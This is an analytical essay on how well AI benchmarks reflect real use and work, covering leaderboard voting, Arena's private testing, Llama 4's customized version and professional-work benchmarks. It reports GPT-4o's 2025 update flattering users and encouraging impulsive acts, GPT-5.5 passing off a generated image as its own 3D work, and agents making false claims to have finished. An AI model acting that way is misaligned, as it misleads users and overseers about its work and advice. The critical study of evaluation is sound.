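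OpenAI measures the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working on a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. OpenAI's employees use fifteen times as many as the median subscriber.

The sevenfold figure combines how hard people's questions are with how often they ask. The heavy users get almost three times as much reasoning per message as typical ones, and they probably send more than twice as many messages. A long chain of reasoning also isn't necessarily useful, since a model can use thousands of tokens on a problem and still get it wrong.

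A more serious problem is that OpenAI defines the overhang as the gap between what its tools can do and how people use them, but measures it by comparing some users with others. If a new model could do twice as much and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow, but the ratio between users would probably stay the same. OpenAI admits that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do.

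OpenAI also reports that 19% of active users of ChatGPT's business plan had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. This doesn't prove that the features saved the time, because people with more suitable work would both use them more and benefit more. Much of the rest of the paper promotes OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for working with governments. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it gives OpenAI an obvious reason to see low use as an adoption problem.

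People may use ChatGPT little because it doesn't meet a need they have. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, a February 2026 essay, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes talk of a capability gap as "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". He points out that only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. If someone can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, he argues, a better model may not change that. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

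The message count doesn't support Evans's conclusion that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. A thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, enough for a short conversation every day. Some of the 80% must also have joined partway through the year, so they sent their messages over fewer weeks. But his main objection doesn't depend on the exact frequency. An accountant who never asks for image generation may have no use for it.

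Evans's explanations have different consequences for benchmarks. If people have no use for an ability, a test for ordinary users can leave it out. If the empty text box keeps people from using it, then they have a need that doesn't appear in the logs, as OpenAI says. Companies could find out which explanation is right by showing a random half of their users how to do something new with the product and checking months later whether they still do it. OpenAI's paper reports no such trial. Until somebody runs one, low use of an ability is weak evidence that people don't need it. A gap between heavy and light users is also weak evidence that people need abilities they aren't using.

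### What people do at work

Employment statistics avoid this problem because they include work whether or not anyone uses AI for it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labor market.

They built two lists from O*NET. The first sorts work by domain, from 23 job families down to single duties such as preparing journal entries. The second sorts it by skill, meaning an activity common to many jobs, such as getting information. They drew batches of tasks from each large benchmark until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then matched each task to every domain and skill it involved. In a check of 90 tasks, its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

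Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families used as domains (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). The measure is coarse because it has few categories, and one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to coverage. SWE-bench covers 3 families with 2,294 tasks, while GDPval covers 11 with 220.

Most of the benchmark tasks involve computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' count and 4% by Anthropic's. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. But software can readily be used in all three fields, since Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and about 70% of the work in the other two as digital. The benchmarks include hardly any tasks that involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

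Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" drives the choice of fields more than employment or economic value does. They think builders favor fields where tasks are easy to write down and answers are easy to check. That is plausible, and RealClawBench did leave out tasks that called for subjective judgement. But Wang and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of fields that benchmarks cover and didn't test it. Most benchmark writers are computer scientists, who know programming better than law, and this alone could produce the same pattern.

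Matching benchmarks to current use could also fill them with programming tasks. Computing and mathematics accounted for 35% of conversations in Claude's chat product in February 2026, the largest share of any field. Benchmarks full of programming tasks are a poor sample of American jobs but a much better sample of what people ask Claude. Critics who say benchmarks ignore "real use" may therefore want the opposite changes from critics who say they ignore "real work".

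Weighting by work requires deciding what to count. If the weights follow the number of workers, low-paid jobs with many employees dominate. If they follow total pay, an hour of a marketing manager's time, at about $80, counts for more than two hours of an editor's, at $37 an hour. Wang and colleagues report both measures and note that benchmarks neglect well-paid management as well as poorly paid personal care. Neither measure gives any weight to helping someone with homework or planning a holiday, although personal use and coursework made up 54% of Claude's chat conversations in February. The measures also don't show whether the people who do a job want an agent's help.

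### What workers want to hand over

Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI or for new opportunities. The respondents don't represent workers in general, since about 30% worked in computing and only 12% were women. Their answers are also too broad to be much help in writing test questions.

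In the WORKBank survey, more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty of their own occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the results to create the 130 tasks in *JobBench*, which cover 35 occupations. They wanted to test the work that people would be glad to give up. They object that other benchmarks of work choose tasks by economic value and so "tell a replacement story", in which the agent replaces the worker.

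Reporters, for example, most wanted to delegate checking facts against reference materials. In JobBench's corresponding task, an agent receives water-quality data, official guidance and health surveillance records from several years. It must find where pollution exceeded legal limits and which communities are at high risk, then assemble a package for publication. GDPval's task for reporters starts later in the process, when someone has already collected a packet of sources and the agent must edit a story. The difference shows why the choice of duty matters. But JobBench's task also goes beyond what the reporters wanted, because the agent must prepare the editorial package as well as check facts.

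Li and colleagues chose occupations by economic value as well as by wishes. They began with those whose average rating was above 3 and then ranked them by total wages. They also kept only duties that an agent could do on a computer and that the researchers could evaluate. Duties that are hard to grade would have been excluded even if people strongly wanted help with them, much as they would be from the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues criticize.

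The best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks in May 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with 83.0% on GDPval. Those two numbers don't measure the same thing. GDPval's counts how often experts found the model's work at least as good as a professional's. JobBench's comes from a model judge that applies chains of yes-or-no criteria, averaging 35.6 criteria per task, and gives credit for a chain only if the agent meets every criterion in it:

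score on a task = total weight of the chains passed ÷ total weight of all chains

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five criteria, it will meet all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring all five makes sense if one wrong fact would ruin a news story, but it lowers scores whatever the tasks are. The gap between the two benchmarks therefore can't show that models are worse at what workers want than at what employers pay for. Testing that would require grading both kinds of task the same way.

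Li and colleagues also compared model scores with the number of research papers and startups focused on each of the 35 occupations. Both numbers were slightly higher where Claude and GPT models scored lower, with correlations of −0.15 for papers and −0.34 for startups. With so few occupations, a correlation of −0.15 could easily arise by chance. At most, these results suggest that developers aren't simply concentrating on the jobs that agents already do well.

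Surveys of what people want from models, like chat logs, are shaped by the tools people already know. A worker who has seen a chatbot invent a source may not want one to check facts, but she might change her mind after using a better model. Workers may also refuse to delegate a duty because they fear for their jobs, even if their customers would like it done faster. And a survey that lists existing duties can't show whether people want help with something that isn't yet part of anyone's job.

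JobBench's final quality check adds another limit. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if, between them, the agents passed more than 90% of its chains. This removes faulty tasks, since a criterion that no agent meets may be wrong. But it also removes sound tasks that no agent can do yet, and workers may most want help with some of these. Li and colleagues could have kept them by having human experts attempt the tasks that the agents failed.

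## Does tuning to the average user make models worse?

People use "overfitting" for two different faults. One is fitting the test itself. Hardy and colleagues describe systems that do well on data resembling their training data but fail on anything else. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, but 200 of the questions have leaked into its training data along with their answers. It will get those 200 right and 60% of the other 800, so it will score 68% without being any better at answering new questions.

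The other fault is tuning a model so closely to a group's average preference that it gets worse at things the average hides, such as rare tasks, the needs of a minority, or accuracy that most people can't check. Keeping the benchmark questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the model will score just as well on new questions from the same people.

Critics of tuning to users usually mean the second fault. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting website that supplied the prompts for Arena-Hard. Its operators called it LMArena in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in early 2026.

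### From votes to a ranking

Besides voting for one of the two answers, an Arena visitor can declare a tie or reject both. A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each language model a single strength, π, and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

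A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in 75% of their contests. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. It can also compare two models that were never paired, using their results against shared opponents.

The formula doesn't depend on who is voting. In this invented example, users rate the value of each model's answers from 0 to 10, then vote for the model they prefer.

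| Group | Share of users | Value of model A | Value of model B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 7 | 6 | A |
| Minority | 30% | 2 | 8 | B |

Model A wins 70% of the votes and leads by about 147 points, but its average value is only 5.5, compared with 6.6 for model B. The majority barely prefers A, while the minority finds it nearly useless. Votes record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so collecting more of them would only measure the lead more precisely. Averaging different people's ratings on one scale is open to objection, but counting votes also relies on an assumption, that every preference matters equally.

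*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard method as treating differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ranking based on pairwise votes can hide whether its top models include a large minority's favorite. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so someone who tries only the top three never tries f, the favorite of 40% of users. The paper then constructs a second population that produces the same result for every pair of models, but in which everyone's favorite is among the top three. No analysis of the vote totals could distinguish the two populations.

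One proposed rule is that no more than 1/k of users should prefer any single model outside the top k to all k models in it. For the top three the limit is a third, so leaving out model f breaks the rule. In experiments based partly on Arena data, Bradley–Terry rankings sometimes broke it too. The method proposed with the rule came much closer to satisfying it, but needs each user to compare several pairs of models.

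### How much voters disagree

These examples matter in practice only if real users disagree substantially. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated preferences from about 128,000 Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025. Voters cared more about accuracy, as scored by another language model, than about any other attribute of an answer. But they differed widely in how much they valued accuracy, and in their tastes for length and tables.

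Fradkin and colleagues then simulated giving each user the one of ten models that suited them best. For 53% of users, this wasn't the model that was best for the average user. The gain was modest, as the personal choices would have a 55% win rate against always using the average user's best model. Since the other 47% of users keep the same model, this implies a win rate of about 59% for those who switch. These are predictions from a statistical model that assumes a particular spread of tastes, not results from a live trial.

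Users may not need to switch models to get answers they prefer. When Fradkin and colleagues added a description of a user's tastes to the prompt, the average user's best model was predicted to beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time. A default tuned to the average does less harm if people can easily change it, although many never will.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports far more disagreement. For 115 active Arena users, the correlation between a person's own Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04. Much of this disagreement may be noise, because one person casts far fewer votes than the whole site. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo, the chess rating method. Because the result changes so much with the ranking method, it is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

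Voters also respond to presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 contests from a French voting site and found that answers with bold text, headers, lists or emoji won more often. Bold text had the strongest association with winning. Adjusting for formatting changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models by a statistically significant amount, and some models that used a lot of formatting fell. But the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985, so formatting explains little of the overall ranking. It could still decide which of two closely rated models comes first, a result that companies advertise.

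### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately, and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025, but none by academic labs.

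Both sides of the dispute that followed had a commercial interest in it. More than half of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*.

Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the best score is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

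The size of the benefit was also disputed. Singh and colleagues gave two different figures from a simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies, about 20 points either way, suggest a gain between these estimates. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is equivalent to winning 53% of contests against an equal opponent, which is a small advantage but enough to pass several close rivals.

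LMArena adds that this advantage disappears as new votes come in after release, but new votes remove only the part due to luck. If the versions really differ, a company can pick the one that Arena's visitors like best, and new votes from similar visitors will confirm the choice. LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether it is positive depends on how closely those preferences match other users' needs. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors lean towards developers, and that one sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

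### Training on Arena data

Companies whose models appear on Arena also receive prompts from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Past prompts help these companies because visitors repeat some of them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were sent again, word for word, in January.

Singh and colleagues measured the value of such data by training a small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, using a language model as the judge, and tested each on MMLU.

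| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The gain is still large, and the MMLU scores suggest it didn't carry over to exam questions.

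The experiment is much weaker evidence that Arena data harms a model. The version with the most Arena data scored only 0.6 points lower on MMLU than the version with none, and it scored higher than the version with 30%. If the data were harmful, more of it would probably do more harm. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, though, so it might miss losses on rare tasks, such as following an unusual format or answering in a less common language.

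### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted on the blog thezvi), which differed from the version the public could download. On April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder (2025).

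LMArena then tested the public version. AI News reports that it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The heise article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customized versions, and that Meta had labeled its customized version "experimental".

Anyone who chose Maverick for its advertised score got a different model from the one that earned it, which is a problem however good the customized version was. The two versions also show how much customization can affect votes. But the votes don't show whether the customized version was less accurate or worse at rare tasks. Voters may have liked its style, and some users would want that. To find out whether tuning made the model worse at anything, someone would need to give both versions the same tests.

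### The GPT-4o update

A clearer example of harm came later that month and didn't involve a public leaderboard. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers and receives scores called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably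 increased the flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased it.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag flattery, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
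- No test measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in a trial, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The trial couldn't be an independent check on the training, because both relied on what people liked at the time. If someone prefers to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant, the flattering answer gets a good rating in both training and the trial. The harm comes later, when the business fails. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

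We can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, said only that each "may have played a part", and published no results from training the model without the new signal. The ratings were also useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even so, this case shows that a model can get worse in an important way while its users approve.

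Flattery can harm the users who vote for it, not only the minority who prefer something else. Giving every user a personalized model wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that learned one person's tastes perfectly might flatter that person even more effectively.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many changes since these disputes. The main ones bear on different complaints.

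| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Limits on repeated prompts, and weights that correct for how often models appear | Duplicates and uneven sampling |
| September 2025 | A "preliminary" label on models tested before release, until enough new votes arrive | Lucky scores from private tests |
| November 2025 | A separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that need the most expertise | Prompts too easy to separate models |
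| May 2026 | Corrections for a preference for the left-hand answer, and for models from the same company as earlier answers in the chat | Biased votes |
| June 2026 | Agent Arena, which tracks behavior such as file downloads and retries | Reliance on votes |
| October 2026 | An index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished | Reliance on votes |

LMArena now applies the "preliminary" label to any model tested anonymously before release. Its reply to Singh and colleagues had proposed such a label only where a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Companies that release a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that it's identical to the one they will release publicly, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

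The same policy still lets companies test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting three. Without those changes, companies can keep choosing whichever version Arena's visitors like best.

Measures of behavior can also have faults. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count all the replies it could judge.

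Better sampling can't fix problems in the ranking method. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena's votes don't fit the assumption that each model has a single strength, and found no sign that uneven sampling around launches was the cause. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that leaderboards using the Bradley–Terry method can be manipulated even when they are run impartially.

### Hard tests can go wrong too

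Voting on new prompts has the advantage that there is no answer key to leak. Hard tests usually have one, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can also train on similar tasks. For example, if a program can check whether an agent has fixed a bug, a developer can have a model attempt thousands of similar bugs and reward every fix that passes. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also used to train them.

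Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's is legitimate and may be how a model learns to fix bugs in general, much as practice problems teach a student algebra. The score becomes misleading when the model improves only on tasks in the benchmark's format. Keeping the test questions private catches memorized answers but not this narrow improvement, because the private questions have the same format as the practice ones.

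The scoring rule can also encourage bad habits, a point Kapoor and colleagues make about medical exams that reward guessing. Suppose each question has four options, and a model knows the answer to 60% and has no idea about the rest. If it says when it doesn't know, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right and scores 70%, but it gives wrong answers to 30% of the questions. A doctor would be better off with the model that admits when it doesn't know, even though it scores lower.

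An exam can easily remove the reward for guessing. If each wrong answer to a four-option question loses a third of a point, a random guess gains nothing on average (¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0). Flattery is harder to penalize, because someone first has to decide when agreeing with the user was wrong. Even with a fair penalty, an exam doesn't resemble a medical consultation, where a patient may leave out the most important symptom.

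### Users' prompts, users' votes, or public targets

Where prompts come from and how answers are graded are separate choices. Chatbot Arena gets both its prompts and its votes from visitors, so critics can easily blame the prompts for faults in the voting. Emoji helped Llama 4 because people voted for answers that contained them. A grader who checked the same answers only for accuracy would have given no credit for emoji.

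User prompts could even have helped OpenAI detect flattery. A grader could have checked the model's replies for unwarranted agreement in real conversations where people asked for advice or described a plan. OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations is similar, but looks for other kinds of misbehavior. The company's math and coding tests had shown no problem, and harder versions probably would not have revealed that the model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

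Benchmarks built from user prompts can lead developers to neglect tasks that users seldom ask for. The Arena training experiment is consistent with this, since the model improved greatly on Arena-like prompts but not at all on exam questions. A test made only of competition mathematics would also encourage developers to neglect some tasks, though different ones.

Developers have more reason to tune a model to a public target, because a high rank brings publicity. This is probably why Meta advertised the score of a version it hadn't released, and it also gives developers a reason to train on tasks that resemble hard benchmarks. But tuning to a private target can make a model worse too. GPT-4o got worse when OpenAI tuned it to private ratings, and it still passed private tests.

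The evidence is strongest against using users' immediate approval as the main grade, especially when developers also train on it. It doesn't justify ignoring votes, since accuracy matters more to voters than anything else Fradkin and colleagues measured. Votes are most useful for qualities that users can judge for themselves, such as whether a summary is readable, and least useful when it would take expertise or several months to find out that an answer was bad.

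There is much less evidence that tuning to the average user weakens a model's rarely used abilities. GPT-4o became a worse adviser, but OpenAI didn't report that it had lost any skill. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same user prompts, rewarding one for winning users' votes and the other for answers that experts had checked. It would then compare the two on tasks that few users request. None of the studies of Arena did this.

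## Do scores on hard tests predict usefulness?

The choice of tasks would matter much less if the models that did best on hard tests also did best at everything else. Someone who only wanted help with email could then rely on a ranking from a mathematics exam. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others, and some researchers summarize each model's scores with a single number.

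### One number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that nobody had run on the same tests. They assume that each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark has one difficulty, D. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with ability. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

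On this scale, GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. The formula gives GPT-4.5 a score of 57% and GPT-5 a score of 88%. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, both would score above 99%, with GPT-5 still slightly ahead.

GPT-5 would come first on every other benchmark too, because σ always rises with ability. If the formula were exactly right, weighting a benchmark by usage would change the scores but not the ranking. The invented models A and B from the opening section also couldn't exist, since A was better at common requests and B at rare ones.

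Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit, but the sample ranges from early models to GPT-5, and newer models are better at nearly everything. It is harder to predict which of two similarly capable models is better at a particular job.

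Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a checked version of SWE-bench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

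The single number also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of economically useful work. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice. The tests people happened to build and run therefore determine how the number is weighted.

### What a correlation can show

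Kearns examined why scores on different tasks rise together, using results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and fell to 0.11 between a task about judging sentences about sports and one about working out who is lying.

In a standard factor analysis, one general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Height and vocabulary also rise together among children of different ages, but measuring a child's height is not a good way to test their vocabulary.

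The evidence that model size explains the general factor is mixed. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and scores with an S-shaped one, the general factor split into three, even without information about size. Kearns's preferred model, which includes both size and the S-shape, predicted 12 of 19 held-out tasks better than a rival method, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. Size probably explains part of the general factor, and better training data or methods could explain some of the rest.

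A high correlation between scores on two tests means that one score helps predict the other across models that differ widely. It doesn't show that both tests measure the same ability, or that training a model for one will make it better at the other.

Scores on a hard test can separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which strong model to buy. Suppose scores on a hard test and an everyday test have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. If the leading models' hard-test scores are only a fifth as spread out as those of all models, and their everyday scores are just as scattered around the trend, the correlation among the leaders is about 0.38.

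### Four tests of professional work

Several benchmarks now use tasks that resemble paid work, so researchers can check whether models that do well on exams also do well at jobs.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Average human time | Grading | Earlier best score | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the output with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, by May 2026) |
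| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | 29 hours | People compare the output with the freelancer's | 2.5% (at release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote | 2 hours | A model judge applies a checklist | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026, revised version) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' own finished projects | Days or weeks | Mostly automatic checks | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, revised version) |

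The percentages aren't comparable between rows. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how often a model's work is at least as good as a person's, while the other two benchmarks measure how often it meets every requirement.

For GDPval, OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose occupations that people do largely on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price list while following international health standards.

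Brand and Burnham (2026) break down the 74% in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie 14%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win or tie 57% of the time, so the model was already ahead of the professionals by this measure. The measure may slightly overstate models' ability, because about 5% of the tasks involve looking ahead to a period that is now over. One is an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web search can now look up what happened.

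The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, but a few long ones raise the average to 29 hours. Graders must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean towards design, video, 3D models and audio.

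The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) is partly due to a test setup that gets more out of the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50 because its tokens cost more. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also used the improved setup and scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so Fable 5 was probably also a better model for this work.

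The center tried replacing the human graders with a model judge. The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice. A measure can therefore rank models roughly correctly and still overstate how much of their work a client would accept.

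For *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues had teams of professionals act out client projects for five to ten days. The teams left behind an average of 166 files per project, including emails, spreadsheets and unfinished documents. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete using those files, and tested them on leading models to make the tasks harder. In a typical short task, the agent has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio by finding the right share price in one file and the right earnings figure in another.

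An agent passes a task only if it meets every item on the task's checklist, which averages about four items. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers and also came first, which raises the same worry as the self-grading in K-Bench. However, the checklists require specific facts, and Gemini's decisions matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 cases. It wrongly passed one of the 84 items checked from its own answers.

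Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of single attempts, 36.7% of the tasks at least once, and 13.4% of them all eight times. If each attempt at any task had an independent 24% chance of passing, the model would have passed 89% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.76⁸). The real figure is much lower because the model failed some tasks repeatedly, and users can't make up for those failures by asking again.

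Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard uses a revised version of the test. Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by 75.5% to 73.5%, but each score has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including brain imaging, circuit design and legal fees. Specialists upload projects that took them days or weeks, and reviewers turn these into tasks with a reference answer. Scripts do most of the grading. Many tasks have a condition the agent must meet to get any credit. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the part is.

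The best agent in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. When another agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, failed, about three quarters of the problems were in understanding the task or choosing an approach. Sun and colleagues conclude that missing specialist knowledge held agents back more than an inability to carry out the steps did.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on 122 public professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 52, fewer than half, even though it had saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier.

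### Low scores and changed rankings

A low score on professional work is consistent with the idea of a single ability. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt from a command line. Under the formula, this gap can mean that the second test is harder. A better test of the idea is whether the models' ranking changes when the tasks change.

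The two benchmarks built from finished projects give some evidence that they do. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 passed about 2.5 times as many projects as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam, so if ability were a single number and both benchmarks had the same slope, Fable 5 should have scored about 47% there, but it scored 22.0%. A flatter slope would shrink Fable 5's expected lead but couldn't eliminate it.

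The 2-point gap on Agents' Last Exam could be due to chance, and Fable 5 had its larger budget only on the Remote Labor Index. Even so, these results suggest that its advantage in visual work did not fully carry over to a wider range of professional tasks. A design studio and an engineering firm could reasonably prefer different models, even if both chose tests of real work.

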